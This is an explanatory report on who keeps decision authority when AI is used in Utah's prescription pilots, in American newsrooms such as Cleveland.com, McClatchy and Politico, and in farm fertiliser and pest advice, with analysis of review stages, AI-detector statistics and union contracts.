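The first pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The AI may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. In the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal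 soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample.

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives the reason that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every decision, and so already met the normal standard of care. That was a fair defence of the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the third, in which most renewals will go out without a doctor's review. The pilot is meant to find out whether that can be done safely.

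The early figures from Utah's pilot of Doctronic's prescription refill AI are not reassuring enough to settle who should make the decision. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a doctor would not have. The sample was small and the doctors work for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

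Disagreements are not always dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents in an update after about three months, and Doctronic rated the disagreements from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that could be exploited deliberately. The office also said it had no robust evidence yet that the pilot benefited anyone, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases.

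In April, Utah approved a second pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes its limits as tighter than those of the first pilot, Doctronic's. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, considers most of the drugs in the first pilot low-risk, but warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that people who agree to one use of AI can quickly end up with far more than they had in mind.

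In October Utah went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's app to issue a patient's first prescription for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An adult patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles and may receive a prescription for a cream or gel 10 to 15 minutes later. The pilot covers mild and moderate acne, and people with severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

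Doctors' oversight of the AI's prescriptions decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two doctors will independently approve each one. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues the prescription and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, doctors review only a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to them. Bruce describes a weekly check of the sample, but the company told patients that a doctor would review 10 per cent of prescriptions each month.

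On the ten-level scale, the pilot goes from level 5 (approval first) to level 7 (review afterwards), skipping level 6, which would have given a doctor a few hours to stop a prescription. From the 101st patient onwards, a doctor who spots a mistake can only contact the patient, who may already be using the cream.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These conditions are sensible, but 500 patients are too few to rule out rare serious reactions. Even if the true rate were 0.6 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 500 patients. The real risk is surely far lower for acne creams, but a state that copied the same three stages for blood thinners would need many more patients before it stopped checking.

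Reviewing a random sample of prescriptions shows how often the AI is wrong but does little to protect any particular patient. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, ten of them wrong, and doctors review a random tenth. Each wrong prescription has a 90 per cent chance of escaping review, and there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten escape. Over a year, the doctors would get a fair idea of the error rate, which would let the company or the state correct the AI's settings. The doctors would then have control over the general rules the AI follows, but no longer over individual prescriptions.

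Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI, and states that the agreement is not an endorsement. Doctronic has accepted that it and its doctors are liable for problems that its AI causes, according to Drug Topics (2026), and it has bought malpractice insurance for the AI. Mello points out that the courts have yet to decide who is responsible in such cases, mostly because nobody has brought the question before them.

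Each Doctronic renewal also carries a doctor's name. In the first phase, that doctor has reviewed the request. Drug Topics reports that a Doctronic doctor will still be listed as the prescriber in the later phases, when the AI decides independently. A pharmacist who receives one of those prescriptions won't be able to tell from the name whether any doctor saw it before it was sent.

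## Who makes the decision when AI is used in newsrooms

A newspaper can print a reporter's byline above text the reporter has never seen, even though readers take the byline to mean that the reporter gathered the facts and stands by the words. The doctor's name on a Doctronic prescription has the same weakness. Journalists have no equivalent of a medical licence, and American law does not require a journalist to approve an article. Each publisher's own rules and, in some newsrooms, a union contract therefore determine who decides.

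### The three parts of editorial authority

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) divides editorial authority into three parts. Decision rights are the power to choose what gets published and how to order and frame it. Epistemic warrant means having recognised grounds for a claim, which journalists get from their training and from rules about checking facts. Responsibility determines who must answer for the result.

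When a newspaper covers a council meeting, the reporter who attended has first-hand knowledge of it, the editor has the right to decide what to publish, and both answer for mistakes along with the publisher. If the editor doubts a sentence, she can call the reporter. A language model can choose the story's opening sentence, but it has only the notes it was given to go on, and nobody can discipline it for getting the meeting wrong.

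Decision rights are close to formal authority, and warrant is one ingredient of effective control.

Sorrentino and colleagues describe two shifts in authority. Inside the newsroom, staff gradually leave judgements to language models without anyone adopting a policy, because the tools are part of the daily routine and their text sounds like the newspaper's own. Authority also moves to the companies that supply the models and distribute the news. These are interpretations of about 200 earlier works, not measurements, and the researchers accept that another team might have organised the material differently. The three parts are still useful for comparing cases.

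The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, started automating its short articles on company earnings in 2014 and went from about 300 of them a quarter to more than 3,000. Editors checked the early articles but later published most without reading them. The software filled in templates with figures from a financial data supplier, so AP made the editorial decisions in advance by setting the rules. Mistakes were easy to trace. In 2015, the software ignored a seven-for-one share split and reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71 per cent that year, when it had more than doubled. AP could fix that kind of error by correcting a rule once, but editors using a language model have no template to correct because the model writes each sentence afresh.

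### Cleveland.com's AI rewrite desk

Cleveland.com is the website of the Plain Dealer, Ohio's largest newspaper. Its newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, hired an "AI rewrite specialist", Joshua Newman. The job is modelled on the old rewrite desk, where staff wrote up the notes that reporters phoned in.

The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026) describes how the desk produces a story. The reporter gathers the facts, types up the notes and quotations, and sends them to Newman. He prompts a version of ChatGPT, supplied by the Ohio paper's owner, Advance Local, to write a full draft. He reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter, who makes any changes and reviews it a final time before publication. Hannah Drown's notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers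 became a 600-word article this way. She says she still outlines the story and decides what the news is.

For a story like this, people keep all three parts of editorial authority. Drown chose the subject and the angle, she had spoken to the sources, and her name was on the article. She was also better placed to review the draft than a radiologist who receives an AI-written report, because she had gathered the evidence before the draft existed and still had in her notes anything important that the AI left out.

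A reporter who has done less reporting on a story is less able to review the AI's draft of it. Some of the desk's stories are rewritten press releases, and a person who has read only the press release can check whether the AI copied it faithfully but not whether the release is true.

Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) that quotations are what the AI is most likely to get wrong, and that Newman and the reporter both verify them. An invented quotation can look genuine, so only someone with the notes or a recording can spot it. Even the New York Times published an AI summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him, according to Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026).

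Atassi told the Review that none of the desk's errors had reached publication. She runs the desk, so this is weak evidence by itself. A staff member told the Post anonymously that the paper's AI stories had minimal guardrails. Quinn disputed this, saying that a reporter and an editor review each one.

The main benefit Quinn claims is an extra workday a week for each reporter, freed by taking the writing out of their work. Atassi says the reporters produce as many stories as before and spend the extra day reporting. Drown, for example, sat at kitchen tables in rural Lorain County with families worried about a land deal.

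The extra day is the newsroom's own estimate, and it leaves little time for checking. The Post reports that the newspaper expects reporters covering three outlying counties to file four stories a day with AI's help. At 20 stories a week, saving eight hours works out to 24 minutes a story. A reporter who spent ten more minutes checking each draft would use up three hours and 20 minutes of her extra day.

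Many critics disliked the idea of a reporter who doesn't write. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, had a more specific objection. He told the Post that AI struggles to judge how credible a source is, what matters to a community and what a story's main point should be. Drafting a story involves making these editorial decisions. His objection is weaker when the reporter gives the model an outline, as Drown does, than when the reporter sends raw notes and the model picks the opening.

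Some of the paper's journalists worried that beginners would lose the practice that teaches them to write. Quinn has suggested giving the rewrite job to new graduates so they learn what makes a good story. This might help, though editing a draft and writing one are different skills. Another journalist was criticised in an annual review for using AI too little, so staff are not entirely free to decline it.

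Accounts differ on when readers learn that AI wrote a story. The Post reports that AI-drafted articles carry both the reporter's name and "Advance Local Express Desk", and end with a note that AI tools helped produce them and staff reviewed them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the desk shares the byline only if the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release, and that otherwise the reporter's name appears alone. Quinn defended this by comparing AI to Microsoft Excel, whose use newspapers don't disclose either.

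The two accounts conflict over articles that AI drafts from a reporter's detailed notes. The Review's version is probably more accurate, because it sets out the rule and Quinn's reason for it, while the Post may have been describing the articles that carried the label. If so, the label depends on how little the reporter did, which makes it a poor guide to how much the AI wrote. But it does identify the articles that the named reporter is least able to check. Two of the paper's AI-generated videos had no AI label when Alex Mahadevan wrote about them for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, in April 2026.

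The safeguard that Quinn describes failed in at least one case in September. Dupré (2026) reports in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI* that Kaitlin Durbin, who covers government for Cleveland.com, found her byline on an Express Desk story published while she was on her honeymoon. The story said that a county's law director was stepping down. Durbin had not written or reviewed it, and it did not draw on her earlier reporting. The paper removed her name and said it had added the byline in error.

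Another staff member may well have checked that story, and one wrong byline doesn't show that the desk is careless. But readers couldn't tell who had checked it. Durbin hadn't made the decision or gathered the facts, but she would have been blamed first if the story had been wrong, much like the operators in Elish's crumple zone.

### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 American states, mostly uses AI later in the process. Its Content Scaling Agent, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, rewrites articles by staff for different lengths, formats and audiences.

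Some reporters discovered the tool by accident. Phillips, in *AI, meet CBA*, quotes a Northwest Labor Press account of Kristine Sherred, a reporter at the News Tribune in Tacoma, who came across a second version of a colleague's feature without his style or byline. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, reports that staff at the Sacramento Bee found out when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own article.

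Rewriting a finished article is in some ways safer than drafting from notes, because the reporter and editor have already checked the facts and a reviewer can compare the two versions. But a shorter version has to leave things out. Suppose an article says that police arrested a man and released him without charge the next day. A summary that ends with the arrest could ruin his reputation even though every sentence in it is true. The reporter who covered the case would notice the omission, but an editor with a dozen summaries to approve might not.

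When the tool arrived, reporters in McClatchy's unionised newsrooms demanded that the company keep their names off the AI versions. Many newsrooms agreed and used editors' names instead, with a notice about AI. This rightly moved responsibility to the person who had decided to run the text. But the reporter still supplied the evidence for the story, and an editor who no longer needs the reporter's name has less reason to ask for the reporter's opinion.

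The unions also objected to how the company introduced the tool. Many of their contracts require notice, usually 30 days, before a newspaper adopts new technology. Unions at the Sacramento Bee, the Idaho Statesman and McClatchy's four papers in Washington State filed grievances, formal complaints that the company had broken their contracts. The Washington journalists went on strike in May over pay and AI, and in July they and their Idaho colleagues ratified a contract that limits how the company may use AI.

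Buchanan (2026), in *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers*, reports that the unions at the same five papers now object to a requirement that reporters use an AI tool. The unions say that the tool has made errors and that the requirement breaches their contracts. Reporters can withhold their bylines from AI-written articles, but that is little help if using the tool becomes part of the job.

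### What is known about the cause of McClatchy's layoffs

On September 10, 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications. *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026), from the US journalists' union the NewsGuild, puts this at about 40 per cent of the company's union members. The count excludes managers and staff at non-union papers. The Miami Herald lost 20 union journalists and five managers, roughly a quarter of its newsroom, including its city hall reporter. The Tacoma paper lost the reporter who covered both city hall and the schools.

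The layoffs came a few months after the AI tool, and many people assumed the two were connected, but the company gave other reasons. *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that the company told staff in a memo that consumer revenue had fallen 41 per cent while spending on local news had stayed flat. An anonymous person close to the decision told the New York Times that the cuts were not about AI and reflected "business performance in some areas".

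McClatchy also told the Idaho union that inability to pay wages was not the reason for the job cuts, as Mills Rodrigo reports. This doesn't show that AI was the reason, because a company with falling revenue may cut jobs that it could afford to keep, especially if it has debts. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*, reports that the chief financial officer compared the debt to a home loan and said that repayments consume much of the company's profitability. Companies also tend to avoid claiming in bargaining that they can't afford to pay, because under American labour law they may then have to show the union their accounts.

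AI could have contributed to McClatchy's layoffs without replacing the people who left, which would require it to do their tasks. The company may have cut reporters partly to pay for AI products. Readers may also be getting answers from AI instead of visiting news sites. Keierleber (2026), in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, reports that the company's newspapers had lost 39 per cent of their unique visitors and 17 per cent of their paying digital subscribers in a year, and that people in the industry blame AI for some of the lost web traffic.

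The Content Scaling Agent is poorly suited to replacing reporters. It can't attend a council meeting, and it needs staff articles to rewrite, so laying off a city hall reporter would leave it with less material. It could more plausibly replace the people who used to shorten and repackage stories. The evidence from the Miami Herald is mixed. The paper hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee AI-written articles, but an employee told Mills Rodrigo that this person now simply reports on real estate.

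AI may still take over the work of the people laid off in September. At a staff meeting on November 6, the chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, said that a restructuring called Project Catalyst would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and provide cash to keep the business afloat. Any articles that now cover the laid-off workers' old subjects should show whether AI has taken over their work. Bryan Clark, an Idaho Statesman columnist who lost his job, said the union would go straight to arbitration if the company replaced union work with AI.

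### Text that goes straight to readers

Cleveland.com and McClatchy publish AI text as articles, so an editor can read it first. Politico, a political news company, launched two products in 2024 that showed readers AI text without an editor reading it first.

The first, Live Summaries, wrote running coverage of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. The coverage appeared near the top of the homepage, outside the system that editors normally use. The second, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let subscribers to the company's professional service generate reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles. No editor reviewed the text from either tool before it reached readers.

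Politico's journalists had just won a contract that required the company to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also required AI used in newsgathering to follow the company's ethical standards and include human oversight. Their union filed grievances in August 2024, and the case went to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides agree to accept.

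The arbitrator ruled on November 26, 2025 that both Politico products broke the contract. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that the live summaries had factual errors and missing context that nobody had corrected, and that the reports had "glaring errors". According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, Politico agreed in 2026 to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries.

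Politico's managers could launch these products or switch them off, but no editor decided whether to publish a particular summary. The reports also cited journalists' articles. A citation suggests that the article supports the sentence next to it, which is untrue if the AI has misread the article. The journalist had no opportunity to correct such an error.

The findings come from the union's announcements, which stress the points it won. Politico did not publicly contest the findings. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision but warned that the company had to adapt quickly. The ruling does not give an error rate, and it interprets one contract, so a publisher without such a contract could still launch the same products.

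USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, uses AI text on a much larger scale. In September 2025 it opened DeeperDive, a chatbot that answers questions from the work of USA TODAY and its sister papers, to all visitors to USA TODAY's website. Taboola, an advertising technology company, created the chatbot. Gannett's *USA TODAY Deploys Taboola’s DeeperDive AI Answer Engine for all Audiences* advertised "trusted answers" and an audience of more than 195 million people a month.

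The company later added the chatbot to its local papers. On October 28, 2026, union journalists at two of them in Ohio, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, began withholding their bylines for 14 days from stories that featured it. They wanted the company to pause the tool and follow its own policy requiring a "human in the loop" before it publishes computer-generated content. According to the NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026), DeeperDive had replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case. The announcement includes no response from USA TODAY Co.

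No newsroom could check every answer from a tool like this. If one visitor in a thousand asks it one question a month, it will give 195,000 answers a month. Spending two minutes checking each one would take 6,500 hours, the work of about 40 full-time editors. If one answer in a hundred is wrong and none are checked, 1,950 readers a month will receive an error that no journalist has seen.

Every reader of an article sees the same text, so when one reader reports a mistake, the paper can correct it for everyone who reads it later. A generated answer may reach only one person, who has no reason to doubt it, and the paper cannot send a correction unless it records who saw which answer. Editors can check an article before publication, but they can control generated answers only through rules about which articles the tool may use and which subjects it must refuse.

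Such rules need careful design. A filter that allowed only names found in the original article would probably not have stopped the error about the murder suspect, because the reporter's name would have been in the byline. Refusing to answer questions about criminal suspects would have stopped it, but would have made the tool less useful. Summaries of individual articles are easier to control, because a paper can have an editor approve one summary per article and show it to every reader. That would satisfy the paper's own policy at a fraction of the cost.

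DeeperDive also moves authority out of the newsroom. Taboola built the tool, USA TODAY Co. chose to use it, and local reporters supplied the facts and the names that readers recognise. Readers are unlikely to blame the supplier when something goes wrong. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that recommended books that don't exist. The list came from a syndication service, but the newspapers apologised for it.

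### What union contracts protect

Union contracts have become the main way for journalists to limit AI in American newsrooms, because those newsrooms have few other binding rules about it. The table lists terms from the disputes above and from Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future*.

| Newsroom | What the contract provides | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 60 days' notice and negotiation over AI that materially affects duties; human oversight of AI in newsgathering | A say in new tools, and a check on the text |
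| McClatchy's Washington and Idaho papers | No replacing staff with AI, no impersonating journalists, no discipline for a chatbot's mistakes | Jobs and responsibility |
| Sacramento Bee | AI may not directly lead to layoffs | Jobs |
| Centre Daily Times, Pennsylvania | Journalists may withhold bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty | Responsibility |
| Akron Beacon Journal | Journalists may withhold bylines for reasons of integrity | Responsibility |

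Most of these terms protect a journalist's job or name. Only Politico's covers whether someone checks the text, and it is the one that led to two products being shut down. A reporter with the right to withhold a byline can avoid blame for a bad article, but the company can still publish it.

The limits on layoffs may be hard to enforce. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee, pointed out that the word "directly" gives the company a lot of leeway. McClatchy could cut a job because revenue has fallen and introduce an AI tool six months later, and the union would have to prove the two were connected. The ban on discipline for a chatbot's mistakes is more practical. Without it, a reporter expected to save 24 minutes on each story could lose her job over an error that the schedule made likely.

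Arbitration is also slow. Politico's journalists waited 15 months for a ruling on live coverage of a convention that had lasted four days.

### How much AI text American newspapers publish

These cases became public because journalists complained or an editor wrote about his plans. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues tried to measure AI use across the whole industry in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

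Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles, 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of AI and human writing. It flagged 1.7 per cent of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Rates were highest for weather stories and among the lowest for stories about war and crime. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, was among the heaviest users even before the rewrite desk opened, largely because of its weather reports.

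Readers rarely learn about any of this. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two of the other 14 had banned it.

All these figures depend on a detector made by Pangram Labs. At least two of the study's eight co-authors, and possibly three, work for the company, so they can't be considered neutral.

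Two of the co-authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, wrote the technical report that introduced the detector. But independent researchers have also tested it and found that it wrongly flags about 0.08 per cent of human writing. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1 per cent.

The effect of such errors is easy to work out. If the detector flags a share *q* of all articles, wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones and catches a share *t* of those that involve AI, the true share of articles involving AI is

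(*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

If *q* is 9.1 per cent, *f* is 0.1 per cent and the detector catches every article that involves AI, the true share is 9.0 per cent. If false alarms were ten times as common, it would still be 8.2 per cent. Missed articles affect the estimate more: the true share rises to 11.3 per cent if the detector catches 80 per cent of them, and to 18 per cent if it catches half. The headline figure is therefore more likely to be too low than much too high, provided that the error rate for opinion pieces in three national papers also holds for local weather reports and high school sports.

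False alarms make up a larger share of flagged articles where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged about 72 (0.71 per cent) of 10,129 news articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. If its false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, people wrote about ten of those 72. The test on old opinion pieces is also consistent with a rate as high as 0.23 per cent, in which case people wrote about 23 of the 72, or nearly a third.

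In a sample of articles, a second detector, GPTZero, matched 78 per cent of Pangram's AI labels and 98 per cent of its human labels. If every AI label that GPTZero didn't match was wrong, and the same share of labels was wrong across all the flagged articles, about 7 per cent of all the articles studied would still involve AI.

Even a perfect AI detector could not show whether anyone had reviewed an article, because it analyses only the wording. A careful editor may check every fact in an AI draft without changing a word, so Cleveland.com's rewrite desk could follow all its own steps and still produce articles that Pangram flags. An editor who rephrased the whole draft without checking anything might escape the flag. Whether a person reviewed the text matters for the law as well as for reputations, since the European Union's disclosure rules exempt AI text that a person has reviewed and takes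 editorial responsibility for.

The "mixed" label is even harder to interpret. It could mean that AI wrote half the article, that a reporter used AI to tidy up a few paragraphs, or that she pasted in a statement that a press office had written using AI. Russell and colleagues found one article, apparently written by a person, that contained an AI-generated quotation probably supplied by the source.

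Their check for errors comes closer to testing human review. They examined 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human, looking for invented or false claims such as fabricated quotations and wrong statistics. They found at least one in 41 of the AI articles and in 5 of the human ones. The samples are small, and papers that rely on AI may have fewer editors, so AI may not explain the whole difference. But all 41 articles had been published, so either nobody checked them or somebody did and missed the mistake, perhaps through automation bias. Telling which would require the newspapers' editing records.

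## Who makes the decision when AI is used on farms

Most farmers work for themselves and can delegate as much of their work to AI as they like, whereas American journalists have used union contracts to stop AI from making some decisions. How much control farmers lose depends on which decisions they delegate.

Seasonal choices, such as which crop to plant, come up a few times a year, and a farmer can think about them for weeks. Field choices, such as how much fertiliser to give the wheat, come up perhaps a few dozen times a season and can take days. Machine choices, such as whether to spray one plant, must be made in a fraction of a second.

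A sprayer with a 36-metre boom might have 72 nozzles. If it travels at 12 kilometres an hour and each nozzle opens or stays shut for every half-metre of ground, the sprayer makes about 1.7 million decisions an hour. Its owner may make a hundred seasonal and field decisions in a year. The machine makes almost all the decisions by count, but the farmer still chooses what to grow, which fields to spray and what to spray them with. More money can depend on each of these choices, since the wrong crop can cost a year's income and a missed weed costs only pennies.

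### How a nitrogen curve becomes a recommendation

How much nitrogen fertiliser to apply is a typical decision about a field. Too little reduces the harvest, and too much wastes money and pollutes water. The standard British guide, RB209, bases its advice on broad classes of soil and rainfall. In six English wheat fields between 2010 and 2012, it recommended between 190 and 210 kilograms per hectare, but the most profitable rates ranged from 10 to 322.

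Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, describe a system for English winter wheat that tries to do better. It starts with a curve that relates yield to nitrogen:

*Y*(*N*) = *a*·*r*ᴺ + *b*·(1 − *r*ᴺ) + *c*·*N*.

Here *N* is the nitrogen in kilograms per hectare and *Y* is the yield in tonnes per hectare. The parameter *a* is the yield without fertiliser, *b* is the level at which the curved part flattens out, and *c* adds a gentle upward or downward slope. The parameter *r* is fixed at 0.9945 and determines how quickly the yield gain from extra nitrogen shrinks.

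With *r* fixed, any three points determine the whole curve, so the software only has to predict the yield at 0, 144 and 288 kilograms. It does so by comparing the field's soil, previous crop, wheat variety and weather with records from Broadbalk, a long-running experiment in Hertfordshire. It then picks the rate that makes

*Y*(*N*) − (*ρ*/1000)·*N*

as large as possible, where *ρ* is the price of a kilogram of nitrogen measured in kilograms of grain.

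For example, suppose *a* is 4, *b* is 12, *c* is −0.01 and nitrogen costs five times as much per kilogram as grain. The best rate is then 196 kilograms of nitrogen, which yields about 7.3 tonnes of grain. Raising the rate to 288 kilograms would add 160 kilograms of grain, but the extra nitrogen would cost as much as 460 kilograms of grain. If nitrogen cost ten times as much as grain, the best rate would drop to 143 kilograms.

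Small errors in the curve can change the recommendation a lot. If *c* were −0.008 in the first case, the best rate would be 222 kilograms instead of 196. The system therefore moves each predicted curve towards the long-run average, and moves it further when the prediction is uncertain. It then adjusts the rate by an amount that worked well in past seasons.

Wang and colleagues tested the adjustment on 53 Broadbalk seasons, each time leaving out the season they were predicting. It cut the typical loss, compared with the best possible rate, from 80 to 61 kilograms of grain per hectare, though that improvement could be due to chance. Attempts to make the predictions themselves more accurate cut the loss by at most 6 per cent. In 2002 and 2022 the unadjusted recommendation led to losses of 2 to 3 tonnes per hectare, and losses in those seasons remained large after the adjustment.

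The historical test probably overstates how well the system would work in practice. Six of the system's ten inputs describe weather between October and July, and the test used the weather that actually occurred. A grower who wants a recommendation when sowing in September has to use forecasts or averages for all six.

### How growers change the plan

In spring, when the fertiliser goes on, the grower types in what has changed, for example that the field is too wet for a tractor. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives this message with the current plan and a summary of the weather, and proposes new doses or dates. It can lower the season's total but not raise it, and it must stay within any limit the grower sets on a single dose. An agronomist, a specialist in crops and soil, approves, changes or rejects the proposal before the grower gets it.

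Two commercial farms and two field trials used the system in the 2025–26 season, and Wang and colleagues logged 18 proposed changes. Six came from weather delays, four from machinery, four from costs and three from the need for enough protein in the grain. For instance, one grower's equipment couldn't handle a dose above 100 kilograms, so the model split it. None of these 17 changes involved disagreement with the predicted effect of nitrogen on yield.

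The eighteenth case was the model's mistake. It applied reasoning meant for animal-feed wheat to a farm growing wheat for flour, where protein matters much more. The agronomist caught the error, and the farm went back to the old plan the same day.

The growers mostly used their control to change when and how the nitrogen was applied. One also asked for a fresh calculation using RB209, which cut that farm's total by 18.2 per cent. The ceiling on the total stops the language model from recommending a wasteful excess, but it also stops the model from correcting an original plan that was too low, so the grower has to go outside the system to fix it.

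The table compares the system with usual practice at the two field-trial sites. Nobody adjusted the plan in the first season.

| Site and season | Nitrogen saved | Yield, system / usual practice (tonnes per hectare) | Protein, system / usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, 2024–25, unadjusted | 38% | 7.16 / 7.52 | 14.08% / 14.90% |
| Site 2, 2024–25, unadjusted | 18% | 10.91 / 11.00 | 11.46% / 12.22% |
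| Site 1, 2025–26, adjusted | 24% | 6.28 / 6.14 | 12.90% / 13.33% |
| Site 2, 2025–26, adjusted | 13% | 6.72 / 6.90 | 14.16% / 13.90% |

None of the differences in yield is statistically significant, but with four plots per treatment the trials could easily have missed a loss that matters to a farmer. In 2023–24, an earlier version of the system recommended 18 per cent more nitrogen than usual practice and did not increase yield.

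The system's weak point is protein, which the unadjusted plan lowered at both sites and at three university trials that season. The drop was statistically significant at four of the five. The adjusted plan produced no significant drop. But flour wheat normally needs 13 per cent protein, and at site 1 the system's crop was just below that level while the crop grown with the usual practice was just above it. A grower could therefore lose the higher price for flour wheat because of a difference that isn't statistically significant.

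It is also unclear whether the growers' changes helped. The trials used different fields in the two seasons, and none compared the adjusted and unadjusted plans directly. At site 1, protein fell by 0.67 percentage points for every 100 kilograms of nitrogen saved in the first season and by 0.61 in the second. The smaller loss of protein may therefore simply reflect the smaller nitrogen saving.

Unlike a radiologist who gives a second opinion on the same X-ray, a grower contributes facts that the software can't infer from its curve, such as that the field is under water or the budget has shrunk. Even if the prediction is accurate, the plan based on it is useless if no tractor can carry it out.

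### Chatbots as farm advisers

A language model can also advise on a whole season. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT-4o in a farm management competition, where it made recommendations for one plot while experienced farmers managed similar ones. OpenAI released that model in 2024 and has replaced it several times since.

The AI's plot finished in the top third for yield. It used irrigation water less efficiently than average and wasn't among the most profitable, partly because of simple decisions about selling the grain, which the AI didn't make. The model also lacked irrigation costs and live weather forecasts, so it had little basis for saving water. The researchers sometimes changed its advice when they had information it lacked, so the result reflects their decisions as well as the model's. It also comes from only one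 entry in one competition.

Without a chatbot, small farmers in poorer countries often get no timely advice. In Ghana, government extension officers advise farmers on pests, but there are very few officers for the number of farmers. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a farmer reports a pest, AI drafts advice, software checks the draft against pesticide rules, and an officer approves or edits it.

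The officers reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions on the tool and made substantial changes to 19 of them, or 14 per cent. Sixteen of the 19 changes concerned which pesticide to use or how much. Without the officers' review, roughly one farmer in eight would have received pesticide advice that a professional considered wrong or incomplete. The officers may have checked more carefully in training than they would on a busy day.

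The design also saves time by reusing approved advice. If a new report matches an old case in crop, pest and growth stage, the software computes a similarity score, weighted 60 per cent on location and 40 per cent on the description of the damage. If the score is 0.83 or higher, the farmer gets the stored answer at once. When the location matches perfectly, the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575 out of 1 to reach that score.

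In a simulation, 59.6 per cent of 1,240 reports got a stored answer. An officer who approves advice for one farmer may therefore be approving it for many others whose fields the officer has never heard about. This may well be worthwhile where officers are scarce, but somebody has to decide when an old approval expires, for example because the government has banned the pesticide. Li and colleagues also surveyed 30 officers, nearly all of those in the pilot, and 36 farmers, but this sample is far too small to represent Ghanaian farming.

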